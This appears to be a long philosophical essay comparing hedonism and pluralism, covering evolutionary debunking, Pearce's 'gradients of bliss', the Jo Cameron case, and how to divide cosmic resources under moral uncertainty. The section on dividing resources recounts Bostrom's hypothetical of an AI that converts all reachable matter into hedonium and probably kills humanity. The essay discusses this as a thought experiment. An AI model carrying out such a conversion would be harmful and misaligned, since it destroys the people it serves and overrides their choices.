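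Pluralists can avoid Parfit's doubt by using smaller cases. We can easily imagine the deceived husband's pleasure, because it is the ordinary pleasure of a happy marriage. But comparing his life with an equally pleasant one in which his wife is faithful shows only that faithfulness has some value. To learn whether faithfulness could outweigh a million times as much pleasure, we would have to imagine that much pleasure.

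### Evolution and the value of accomplishment

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003), like Eden Lin, compares a real life with one in an experience machine that feels exactly the same. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and enjoys both, while Q only has the experiences. Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from the hedonist's claim that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, and he asks where such reactions come from.

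On Crisp's account, people learned to prize accomplishment because hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably received more food, esteem and status from the rest of their group. Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, quotes a later version from Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good*, which also covers authenticity. In that version, valuing honesty aids survival by helping people avoid deception and understand the world. Crisp suggests that our valuing of accomplishment might be "a kind of collective bad faith", but concedes that the evolutionary story alone doesn't show that accomplishment has no value of its own.

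Crisp adds that the importance of an achievement seems to depend on what we compare it with. Writing *War and Peace* looks small beside creating the universe, and if we were all about as clever as Einstein, we might not think much of doing physics at his level. And if fulfilling one's potential is what matters, it is unclear why Mozart's achievements should count for more than those of a mouse that excels by the standards of mice. Crisp thinks enjoyment is less open to such doubts. These doubts are fair when applied to accomplishment, but they have less force against friendship, since a friend doesn't seem less valuable when other people have friends too.

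Fletcher replies that evolution explains our attachment to pleasure just as well. Early humans who enjoyed eating, mating, hunting, and learning about the world and each other would have been more likely to survive and reproduce. Individuals and societies that valued pleasure would also have had an advantage. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should cast doubt on the value of pleasure too. Fletcher also says Crisp needs to explain why evolution undermines some beliefs but not others, such as beliefs about mathematics.

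Crisp does point out that all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain, while some cultures put much less weight on individual achievement. But we would expect evolution to produce universal attitudes, so universality is a weak defence against Fletcher's objection. The same defence might also apply to friendship, which people value in very different societies.

A better defence is that we know the value of pleasure in a special way. Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit our apparent perception that our own pleasure is good by tracing it to emotional reactions, as critics have done with many moral judgements. This is close to the acquaintance argument, so it faces Carlsmith's objection that feeling pleasure may not tell us we have reason to promote it. If Katz is right, evolutionary explanations could undermine the belief that accomplishment is good without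 undermining the same belief about pleasure, but the belief about pleasure needs another defence if Carlsmith is right.

Without that protection, a hedonist could lose more than a rival theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to debunk the view that we have special reasons to favour ourselves or people close to us. They think the principle that everyone's good matters equally survives. Kahane, in an objection Bramble discusses, replies that evolution probably also gave us the belief that pain is bad. A utilitarian who gave up that belief, and the belief that pleasure is good, would still think that everyone's good mattered equally but might have no idea what their good was. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) returns to these arguments and takes a more sceptical view, partly because equally well-placed people disagree.

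Hedonists also rely on imaginary cases. Crisp describes R, whose life is as much like P's as possible, except that she feels no enjoyment or suffering. She still writes the novel and makes the discoveries, perhaps from a sense of duty. Crisp doubts that this life has any value for her. If Hare is right, we should distrust this reaction too. In ordinary life, a person who enjoys nothing is often seriously depressed, so we have learned to pity anyone in that state.

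Smart's argument about cheese also works against the idea that only experiences can benefit us. Most benefits we know of affect someone's experience sooner or later, so we may have mistaken a usual effect of a benefit for the benefit itself. A hedonist who trusts our reaction to R but dismisses our reaction to Q needs a reason for treating them differently.

### How much the revulsion should count

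We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change our minds. We start with the odds of pluralism against hedonism, and multiply them by the chance of the evidence if pluralism is true divided by its chance if hedonism is true. Suppose that these are the only two theories, and that a person is 95 per cent likely to feel revulsion at hedonium if pluralism is true. If revulsion is 80 per cent likely given hedonism, the odds shift towards pluralism by a factor of:

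0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

If revulsion is only 20 per cent likely given hedonism, the factor is:

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

| Chance of revulsion given hedonism | Factor | Someone 50% confident in pluralism becomes | Someone 20% confident becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 23% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 54% |

The dispute is about how likely people would be to feel revulsion at hedonium if hedonism were true. Smart, Hare and Crisp give reasons to think the chance is high, because upbringing and evolution could produce the revulsion even then. If these causes would produce it just as reliably whichever theory was true, the chance is 95 per cent under both, and the revulsion is not evidence for either. A pluralist who thinks people can recognize value when they consider a case carefully will put the chance under hedonism much lower. Experience machine surveys give hedonists some support, because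 fewer people refused once researchers had removed some of their other motives for refusing.

Asking more people may not help much. If a second person's revulsion were independent evidence, we would multiply by 4.75 again, for a combined factor of about 23. But if both people learned to value friendship from similar childhoods, we could already expect the second to react like the first, whichever theory was true.

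A calm reaction could be more informative than revulsion. If revulsion is 80 per cent likely given hedonism and 95 per cent likely given pluralism, its absence is 20 per cent likely given the first and 5 per cent likely given the second. Feeling no revulsion would then favour hedonism by four to one. Committed hedonists would be poor test subjects, though, because their theory may have changed how they react.

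### Repugnant extremes for pluralists

Pluralists face repugnant cases too. One is a world full of knowledge but without any joy, and Pummer's lopsided lives also contain pain. Barta observes that utility monsters can arise for objective values as well. If a being could turn food, energy and other people's labour into knowledge far more efficiently than anyone else, a pluralist who simply adds up goods might have to sacrifice everyone's friendships to its research.

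Some pluralists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and extreme cases test this view too. Crisp asks whether we really think a criminal should be punished when the punishment does nobody any good. Fletcher mentions Kant's view that a community about to leave its island and disperse should first execute its last murderer.

Fletcher thinks Crisp would find a milder case harder to answer. Suppose two worlds have equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people. In one, the virtuous have 110 units of wellbeing and the vicious have 100, while in the other the figures are reversed. The total is the same, so a hedonist who adds up pleasure has no reason to prefer either world, but many people would prefer the one where the virtuous do better. They can hold this view without wanting to execute anyone or reduce total wellbeing.

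The extreme cases also count against some versions of pluralism. A pluralist who adds up goods will choose a world of nothing but pleasure once pleasure takes few enough resources to produce, so revulsion at such a world counts against this view too. Suppose half of our confidence in pluralism belongs to this version, and that the chance of revulsion is 20 per cent given either this version or hedonism, and 95 per cent given the other versions of pluralism. The chance of revulsion given pluralism as a whole is then the average of 20 and 95 per cent, or 57.5 per cent, and the factor in favour of pluralism falls from 4.75 to about 2.9.

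Pluralists can avoid many of these results by multiplying the values of different goods together or capping each value. But if they choose the rule only after seeing which outcomes repel us, the rule's fit with our reactions is weak evidence that it is true.

### Whether there is an answer at the extremes

All these arguments assume that one of the theories is right about hedonium. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander doubts this. He compares our moral sense to a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases. Many rules fit the ordinary examples we learn from, so two people can learn different rules without noticing.

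Alexander imagines what would happen if people followed some of these rules to the extreme. Utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin. Religious believers would spend all their time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Since he wants to follow several rules at once, all these outcomes repel him.

As a subjectivist, Alexander thinks ethics is about our own conception of morality. If that conception contains several rules that conflict in extreme cases, it may not settle what to do in those cases. This is also a problem for the GDP analogy, which depends on people knowing whether they would stop maximizing pleasure, because someone torn between the rules may have no definite answer. Smart, who also traces basic moral principles to attitudes, describes a similar conflict. He says the electrode operator leaves us "pulled two ways at once", and that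 there may be no ethical system that appeals even to the same person in different moods.

Reflection may not settle the conflict for a subjectivist. Two people could start with the same mixture of attitudes, reflect equally carefully and reach opposite conclusions about hedonium, and on a subjectivist view neither would have to be mistaken.

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, can say that hedonium is either good or bad, regardless of how we learned our moral concepts. Alexander accepts that his problem doesn't arise for ethical naturalists, who believe that moral facts are part of the natural world and can do whatever is actually ethical. Ross was a realist but not a naturalist, and Smart notes that a philosopher like him can likewise say that his principles are true whether we like them or not.

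Realists think there is an answer, but they still have to find it. Many of them rely on intuition, and *Revisionary Intuitionism* gives reasons for caution. Some societies have accepted slavery or the killing of disabled infants, and plausible-seeming intuitions can conflict. A realist can respond by trusting only the most reliable intuitions. But if those are all about ordinary life, they won't help decide between the theories, because hedonists and pluralists already agree about those cases.

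## Gradients of bliss as a compromise

Hedonists and pluralists can agree on a policy without settling which theory is true. In his essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, the philosopher David Pearce (2017) proposes one that he thinks people with very different values can support. The first part is the *abolitionist project*, which would use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. The second part would raise the normal range of mood until an ordinary day felt better than today's best moments. Moods would still rise and fall, but never below neutral. Pearce calls these variations *gradients of bliss*.

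Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks preventing suffering always comes before creating pleasure. In a 2025 interview on his website, HedWeb, he accepts the label "lexical", meaning happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He therefore sees ending suffering as a duty and the bliss as mostly a bonus.

### Set points and adaptation

Pearce's argument for changing our biology starts from the *hedonic set point*, the level of mood around which a person fluctuates over a lifetime. He cites twin studies which found that it is partly heritable. Good and bad events move people away from their set point, but people adapt. He says that six months after an accident that paralyses all four limbs, people are typically as happy as they were before. He concludes that wealth, peace and even eternal youth would leave people little happier on average than hunter-gatherers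 were. HedWeb's evolutionary explanation is that restless discontent helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, while contented, unworried animals often got eaten.

This conclusion is too strong. Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people in the conditions they live in. Height is highly heritable, yet better food has made whole populations taller. Pearce admits that his claim is hard to prove without much better brain scanning. But his plan needs only the weaker claim that changing genes can make a large difference to mood.

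Pearce also needs evidence that people can feel very good without losing their judgement, so he points to *hyperthymic* people, a small minority who are nearly always very happy. Unlike people with mania, they respond sensibly to what happens around them, and he describes them as energetic, productive and creative. Their moods still vary, but at a higher level than most people's.

### Jo Cameron

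Two years after Pearce's book appeared, doctors reported a patient who resembles part of what he describes. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a 66-year-old woman, who has since identified herself publicly as Jo Cameron. After hand surgery in Inverness, Scotland, that is normally very painful, she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took only paracetamol. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

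Cameron has a common genetic variant that makes an enzyme called FAAH less active, and a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA near the FAAH gene. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron had about 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood than the average of four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and is only partly insensitive to pain.

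In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) copied the deletion into human cells and found that it roughly halved the activity of the FAAH gene. In Cameron's skin cells, more than 1,100 other genes were unusually active or inactive. One that scientists have linked to mood was about ten times as active as normal, though nobody has shown the same in her brain.

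Cameron's case shows that someone can marry, raise children and stay active into her late sixties with almost no pain or anxiety, but not that she lives in bliss. Her doctors describe her as happy and optimistic, though a score of zero means only that she reported no symptoms. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, and severe arthritis damaged her hip without causing pain. Pearce wants to replace pain with a warning that feels less bad, whereas Cameron seems to have lost much of the warning. She also reported memory lapses.

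Giving other people her temperament would be difficult. By 2023, no drug that blocks FAAH had entered clinical use. One failed to relieve arthritis pain. Another caused a fatal brain syndrome in a trial, and researchers later attributed the syndrome to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

### How Pearce would raise mood

Pearce considers three methods. He rejects constant brain stimulation for now because it makes people insensitive to their surroundings and uninterested in raising children. Better drugs might lift mood steadily without making people want ever larger doses, but he doubts that even committed abolitionists would give every child a cocktail of drugs from birth.

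Pearce prefers genetic changes. Parents would begin by screening embryos, and might later add extra copies of genes that promote hyperthymia. He expects this to happen without a grand plan, because most parents would choose a happy child over a depressed one, and their children would make the same choice from a higher baseline of happiness. For other animals, he proposes replacing farmed meat with meat grown from cells, using contraception to limit wild populations, and eventually rewriting the genomes of wild species. He expects the project to take centuries.

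### A scale from +70 to +90

Suppose that human mood now runs from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and that genetic engineers add 80 to every level. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can yet measure mood in such units. For a scientist, the change might look like this:

| Event | Mood now | After the change | Uniform maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her best friend dies | −10 | +70 | +90 |
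| An experiment fails | −4 | +76 | +90 |
| An ordinary afternoon | +1 | +81 | +90 |
| An evening with friends | +6 | +86 | +90 |
| An experiment succeeds | +9 | +89 | +90 |

The differences between events stay the same, so she can still learn from them. If she expects an experiment to bring +3 and it brings −4, the result is 7 points worse than expected. After the change she expects +83 and gets +76, so the disappointment is the same. She can also make the same choices. An experiment with an equal chance of success and failure averages +2.5 now and +82.5 after the change, so it is better than an ordinary afternoon in both cases. With a uniform maximum, every option gives her +90, so her mood can't guide her choices.

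Pearce uses this point to answer the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who compared emotion to a compass and said that one stuck on north is worthless. Pearce replies that a hyperthymic person's compass still moves, but within a range further north. Some severely depressed people also have better and worse days, but even their better days are bad. This supports Pearce's claim that a fall from +89 to +76 wouldn't hurt merely because +76 is lower.

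He also expects such dips to warn people of danger at least as powerfully as suffering does. That is harder to believe without a test. A person with a hand on a hot stove has to move it immediately, and a slightly less wonderful feeling might not be enough to make them do so.

Adding 80 to every mood doesn't preserve every choice, either. It preserves a person's ranking of ways to spend an afternoon, but it can change choices that affect how long she lives. Suppose a woman who wants as much pleasure as possible is considering a mountain climb that would raise her mood by 5 points for ten hours, a gain of 50. The climb also carries a one in 10,000 chance of death. If she died, she would lose 300,000 waking hours, so the expected loss is 30 hours. If her average mood is +1, those hours are worth 30 and she should go. If it is +81, they are worth 2,430 and she should stay at home.

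### The utilitronium shockwave

In *On Utilitronium Shockwaves Versus Gradients of Bliss* (2013), the essay that Qualia Computing excerpted, Pearce asks why gradients attract some people while utilitronium, or hedonium, appeals to almost no one. He thinks classical utilitarianism, which weighs pleasure and pain equally, seems to require a *utilitronium shockwave*, which means launching self-copying probes at close to the speed of light to convert all the matter they can reach, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium. The shockwave may be thousands of years away, but classical utilitarians can't ignore it for that reason, because they think pleasure matters equally whenever it occurs.

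Pearce gives several reasons for preferring gradients:

- People feel that they would survive a large rise in mood with their memories and values, but that undifferentiated bliss "wouldn't be me".
- Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad events, so uniformly blissful minds couldn't look after themselves or anything else.
- Minds that respond to their surroundings can sustain their happiness indefinitely.
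- Utilitronium can motivate only a rare kind of person who is drawn to its simplicity.

He puts little weight on the first reason. He doubts that a lasting self is a coherent idea, and notes that people rarely complain about losing their sense of self during an orgasm. The last reason is about what people will support, so it gives a classical utilitarian no grounds for thinking gradients are better.

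The philosopher Toby Ord said that negative utilitarians would support destroying the world. Pearce, a negative utilitarian, replies that classical utilitarianism is more destructive because it would require erasing even a rich and happy civilization to make utilitronium, whereas a negative utilitarian has no further duties once suffering has ended.

This is a fair point about a world without suffering, but reaching that world may take centuries. If reducing suffering always takes priority, a painless end to all life today would be better than centuries of progress with some suffering along the way. Pearce replies that negative utilitarians could never persuade people to accept this, that plotting it would cause more suffering, and that only humans or their successors can help wild animals. These are practical reasons, so his own support for gradients also depends on what people can do.

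### Why a hedonist would stop there

A hedonist can ask what is special about the range from +70 to +90. If people spend equal time at every level, they average +80, and a uniform +90 would give an eighth more pleasure. Pearce says the dips needn't be deep. With a range from +89 to +90, the loss compared with a uniform +90 would be only about half a per cent. But he also says nobody knows how intense pleasure can become, and a hedonist has no reason to stop at +90 if +900 is possible.

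A hedonist also has no final reason to preserve persons, unless the greatest pleasures require them. Pearce answers that somebody has to keep the civilization running. This is a good reason as long as conscious beings do the work.

Pearce himself undermines the practical case for gradients in another essay, *Life in the Far North*. He says there that a traveller needs a compass only until reaching the destination, and that people might eventually hand over everything unpleasant or dull to machines. In an interview on HedWeb, he argues that no ordinary digital computer can become a unified conscious mind. If he is right, computers could repair a world of hedonium without needing moods, and the hedonist would no longer have a practical use for gradients.

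Pearce's argument about children has a similar limit. Minds in constant bliss might die out if they had to compete with minds that wanted offspring, but they wouldn't have to if a single powerful agent made and maintained them all.

### What a pluralist would lose

Pearce lets pluralists go on valuing friendship, art and scholarship, but he asks them to remember what it is like to catch a hand in a door. They would have no patience with someone who told them to think about the finer things in life, and he argues that other people's agony should seem just as urgent. The argument is persuasive about agony but less so about mild disappointment or grief, which a pluralist may consider part of caring about something.

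Achievement survives the change fairly well. A discovery is just as real when it brings the scientist +89 instead of +9, and a failure still gives her a reason to try again. Pearce adds that low mood often makes people give up, while high mood strengthens motivation. *Philistine*, part of his essay on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, also questions whether artists need inner torment to produce great work. Courage is harder to preserve, because it involves facing something frightening. If Cameron really never panics, staying calm in a road accident takes no courage.

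Grief is the hardest case. When the scientist's friend dies, her mood falls to +70, the lowest it can go. She would have given up a great deal to prevent the death, and in that sense she is still attached to her friend. But even at the funeral, she feels better than anyone now feels on a happy occasion. Pearce would keep "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety and guilt, which serve the same purposes without feeling terrible. An analogue of grief might make her stop work, look for company and think about her friend. A pluralist who believes that sorrow is the fitting response to a death will say that her response still lacks something.

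Pearce compares such objections to doctors' early resistance to anaesthesia. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, some people in the 1840s believed that pain was vital to surgery. The comparison is useful because people do invent reasons for pains they are used to. But a surgeon can mend a broken leg whether or not the patient feels pain, whereas the pluralist wants to keep the mourner's sorrow itself. The pluralist could still accept losing that sorrow, because an end to all agony may be worth more, even if sorrow is valuable.

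Friendship seems safe at first, because an evening with friends still rates 5 points higher than an ordinary afternoon. Pearce says someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven, or philosophy to pushpin, can keep those preferences when their mood is raised. He also hopes people will use the same technology to become more empathetic.

A hedonist creating new minds, however, may have less reason to give them friends. In the earlier example, a mind with 20 friends needs 1.2 times the resources of a solitary one. Suppose solitary minds average +1 and sociable minds +6. With 1.2 units of resources, the hedonist gets 6 from a sociable mind or 1.2 from solitary ones, so friendship is well worth the extra resources. If we add 80 to every mood, the sociable mind gives 86 and the solitary ones give 1.2 × 81 = 97.2. Friendship still adds 5 to each life, but the same resources now produce more pleasure in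 solitary minds.

Gradients also don't guarantee contact with reality. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could have moods that rose and fell between +70 and +90 in response to imaginary friends and discoveries. Pluralists who care about contact with reality would have to ask for it separately.

### *Brave New World*

People often object to engineered happiness by citing *Brave New World*, in which a ruling elite keeps its subjects docile with a pleasure drug called soma. Pearce agrees that Huxley's society is static, loveless and shallow, but argues that better technology could make people more curious and affectionate. *False Happiness*, another part of his essay, says that we shouldn't judge every future civilization that uses such drugs by a single fictional one. *Things Go Wrong* adds that the idea that engineered bliss for everyone is inherently wrong rests on "obscure metaphysics".

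These replies answer the objection that happiness must make people stupid. Huxley's worry about power is more serious. Pearce answers on HedWeb that very happy people don't let others boss them around, whereas depression tends to make people submissive. He may be right about confidence, but people also resist oppression because it makes them miserable. If losing her freedom only took the scientist from +86 to +75, she might not think a dangerous rebellion was worth it, especially since she would now lose so much more pleasure by dying.

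Pearce expects that once people stop ageing, society will have to restrict who can have children so that the population doesn't exceed what the planet can support. He says this offends his own libertarian instincts. A pluralist would consider that loss of freedom bad even if everyone remained blissful.

### How long both sides could agree

In the near term, hedonists and pluralists have good reasons to support most of Pearce's plan. Both want less agony and depression. If +90 were the highest possible mood, raising people's average mood from 0 to +80 would give hedonists eight-ninths of the improvement they could hope for in those lives. Pluralists would get the same increase in pleasure and could keep most of the other things they value.

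Most hedonists, though, would treat gradients as a stage on the way to something better. Pearce says that strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients "for the foreseeable future". They would have reason to stop working for them once an agent could produce more pleasure without persons, and machines could maintain that pleasure. Some hedonists might keep gradients if they valued pleasure by the bounded formula *p*/(*p* + 1). On that formula, a world with 80 units of pleasure is worth 0.988 and one with 90 is worth 0.989, so the gain would hardly justify a serious risk. A negative utilitarian could keep gradients too, because nobody in a world of gradients would suffer.

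Pluralists could accept gradients permanently if people still had real friends, knowledge and freedom, and if pluralists were willing to give up painful grief. They and most hedonists can therefore support gradients for a limited time and for different reasons, but the policy is not a stable middle position between the theories. Pluralists who agree to it would need some protection in place before hedonists no longer needed persons.

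## Dividing resources while the dispute is unsettled

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a different compromise, dividing the universe. He imagines an AI whose makers have told it to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The AI might then turn everything it could reach into hedonium. We would probably all die, since running human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom proposes letting the AI convert "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". People and animals could flourish there, and the AI would still have a hundred billion other galaxies to use for pleasure.

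Bostrom admits that hedonistic utilitarianism forbids the preserve, because the theory permits only the action that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. He thinks someone can choose the preserve and still give morality great weight, since the lost pleasure is a small fraction of the total.

Haggstrom objects that the two plans differ only in what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. Keeping the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Defending it by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that a person who acts on it is taking morality seriously.

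If a hedonist is certain of the theory and controls everything, Haggstrom is right, and the preserve is just a loss. But someone who isn't certain may want to protect what would matter if hedonism were false. And if hedonists and pluralists each control some of the resources, both may do better by dividing them than by fighting over them.

### When 1 per cent is enough

Let *R* be the share of resources that the agent reserves for pluralists. Suppose that value for the hedonist rises in proportion to the resources used for hedonium, so it equals 1 − *R*. Suppose that value for the pluralist rises quickly at first and then levels off:

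pluralist value = *R* / (*R* + 0.0001)

To keep the example simple, ignore any pleasure in the pluralists' share and any value that pluralists see in hedonium.

| Share reserved for pluralists | Hedonist value | Pluralist value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |

With 1 per cent reserved, each side gets about 99 per cent of what it could have had. The sum of the two percentages is largest when 0.99 per cent is reserved.

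We can interpret the pluralist's curve using Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value in *No Easy Eutopia*, where one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than getting the second for certain. By the same reasoning, this pluralist would keep a guaranteed 1 per cent of the universe rather than gamble on getting all of it or nothing, unless the chance of winning was above 99 per cent.

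Many people may feel this way. MacAskill and finm describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, living on a restored Earth or beyond. Intuitively, they strongly prefer a guarantee of this future to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. But they conclude that this intuition is mistaken, so a pluralist who is easy to satisfy at first may not be after reflection.

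In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest an even smaller reserve, with 0.01 per cent of resources going to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. They estimate that, from an ordinary human perspective, this could be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything. The curve above gives only 50 per cent at that share, and its constant would have to be one-ninth as large to give 90 per cent. Their estimate relies on digital minds creating astronomical wealth, which could make even a tiny share enormous by today's standards.

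### Trading for a better division

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines when people with different moral views can reach such a deal. In one example, most people want something like the common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants to maximize total wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy. Even a very small minority might get this deal, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and will give them up for little in return.

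Differences in attitudes to risk also make a deal possible. Suppose hedonists and pluralists would otherwise compete for the whole universe, with a 99 per cent chance that the hedonists win. If the whole universe is worth 1 to the pluralists, their expected value from competing is 0.01, but a guaranteed 1 per cent of the resources would give them 0.99. The hedonists lose nothing by agreeing, because to them 99 per cent for certain is worth the same as a 99 per cent chance of everything.

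The two sides could also share the same resources. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good", and gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Whether hedonists would accept depends on how much bliss they give up. Suppose each side controls half a unit of resources and, as in the earlier example, a whole unit yields 1,200 units of pleasure as hedonium but 120 in sociable minds. Without a deal, the hedonist counts 600 from their own half and 60 from the pluralists' half. They would prefer a shared society that used the whole unit only if it produced more than 660. Pluralists would join only if it achieved more than half of the value they could get from all the resources.

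Very capable AI might make trade easier. According to Forethought, AI could make contracts impossible to break and search for bargains that people would never have found. But both sides still have to want the agreement.

### When the division fails

If the pluralist's value is also proportional to resources, a reserve of 1 per cent is worth only 1 per cent of the maximum. Each extra galaxy for one side is then an equal loss to the other, unless they can find a hybrid good. Forethought thinks large gains from trade between such views are unlikely, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific.

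People with similar views may have less to trade than people with different ones. Two people who worship different gods can't easily share a temple, but either might make a deal with an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that hedonistic utilitarians can disagree about which experience is best. Two hedonists who disagree about this would both want every galaxy, so each might get a better deal from a pluralist who is content with one galaxy.

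A division can also fail because one side thinks the other's world is bad, not just worthless. Suppose a pluralist values the best pluralist world at 1 and a universe full of hedonium at −1. If 99 per cent of the universe becomes hedonium and 1 per cent is preserved for pluralist ends, the preserve adds about 0.99 and the hedonium subtracts 0.99. The total is about zero, no better than an empty universe. Hedonists might object to the preserve too. For a negative utilitarian like Pearce, the suffering in one galaxy of ordinary lives would outweigh any amount of bliss elsewhere. He might accept the preserve if its inhabitants lived on gradients of bliss.

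Threats are another danger. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals. Alice, who doesn't, threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. Someone could similarly extort resources from hedonists by threatening to create minds in agony.

Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to good things and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they count a hundred times as much, it is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the future is worse than nothing. Forethought concludes that if people can prevent such threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except those on which value rises in proportion to resources. If they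 can't, the prospects are poor on most of the other views too.

A majority might also refuse to trade at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it could ban the most valuable goods, and compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might see as banning some of the best experiences available. A pluralist majority could likewise ban hedonium, even around distant stars.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that moral trade is important only if some people, but not all, hold the correct moral view and have significant power, which it considers a quite specific and perhaps unlikely combination. This objection matters if the aim is to make the future good according to the true theory, but it matters less to hedonists and pluralists who want to do well by their own standards, because they can gain from a deal even if both are wrong.

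A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggests that if humanity will probably miss the best future anyway, it might do better to aim for one that is very good, resilient and easier to reach. An easily satisfied pluralist could see the preserve as such a future. Moorhouse allows in the same thread that someone could be content with a good future in their own part of the universe, provided the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. He says such views may be less tenable than they first appear, but he doesn't think they are totally doomed.

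### Choosing when you aren't sure

A single person can face the same conflict. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in pluralism and 10 per cent confident in hedonism, and you must tell a powerful agent what to do. You could maximize expected value by multiplying each outcome's value under each theory by your confidence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the outcome with the highest total.

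To do this, you need a common scale. Let a universe full of hedonium, if hedonism is true, be worth *M* times as much as the best pluralist world, if pluralism is true. With the easily satisfied pluralism of the earlier example, the expected value of reserving a share *R* is:

0.9 × *R*/(*R* + 0.0001) + 0.1 × *M* × (1 − *R*)

If *M* is 1, the best reserve is about 3 per cent. It shrinks as *M* rises, and above 90,000 it is zero. You would then tell the agent to turn everything into hedonium, even though you think hedonism is probably false. If the pluralist's value is proportional to resources, the reserve drops to zero as soon as *M* passes 9.

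Another approach is to treat the theories as if they were two parties making a deal. The economist John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that multiplies together what each party gains compared with having no agreement. We can give the theories different weights by raising each gain to the power of your confidence in it. If both would get nothing without an agreement, you choose the *R* that maximizes:

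(pluralist value)^0.9 × (hedonist value)^0.1

Multiplying all the hedonist's values by a million doesn't change which *R* is best, so *M* drops out.

| *M* | Expected value, easily satisfied pluralism | Expected value, proportional pluralism | Bargaining, easily satisfied pluralism | Bargaining, proportional pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
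| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 90% |

The percentages are the shares reserved for pluralists. Bargaining protects the theory with smaller stakes by ignoring the size of the stakes. Someone who believes that far more is at stake if hedonism is true may think this is a mistake.

The bargain also depends on what would happen if the two sides didn't agree. Suppose a parliament in your head has 90 pluralists and 10 hedonists. If a simple majority decides, the pluralists can take everything. If a random draw decides whose plan to follow, the pluralists have a 90 per cent chance of getting everything and the hedonists a 10 per cent chance. If pluralism is easily satisfied, any reserve for the pluralists between 0.09 and 90 per cent would leave both sides better off than the draw. A reserve of 3 per cent would give the pluralists 99.7 per cent of their maximum and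 the hedonists 97 per cent.

A further problem is that when real people bargain, those with more power can demand more. Shulman and Bostrom say that weights based on bargaining come "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and don't show how someone who cares about the vulnerable should help them. They also point out that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead a person to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if that person thought this was unlikely to be best. They find it more plausible that we should set aside something for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better not to.

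### Whether doubt would stop a hedonist

Some pluralists who worry about hedonism are not very worried that hedonists would replace rich and happy lives with hedonium, because they expect hedonists who think about the long-term future to take moral uncertainty seriously.

We can test this by reversing the numbers. Suppose a hedonist is 90 per cent confident in hedonism and 10 per cent confident in easily satisfied pluralism. If *M* is 1, she maximizes expected value by reserving about 0.3 per cent of resources for the pluralists, which gives them 97 per cent of what they could have had. But once *M* is above about 1,100, she reserves nothing. If she instead thinks pluralist value is proportional to resources, she reserves nothing even when *M* is 1. Under the bargaining rule, she reserves about 0.3 per cent for easily satisfied pluralism and 10 per cent for the proportional kind, whatever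 *M* is.

Doubt could lead the hedonist to spare human civilization, but it might not, and in most of these cases she still turns nearly everything else into hedonium. The result depends on how she compares the stakes as well as on whether she admits she could be wrong. Nobody has tested what people would do with this much power. Haggstrom, who isn't defending hedonism, says he doesn't know what he would do.

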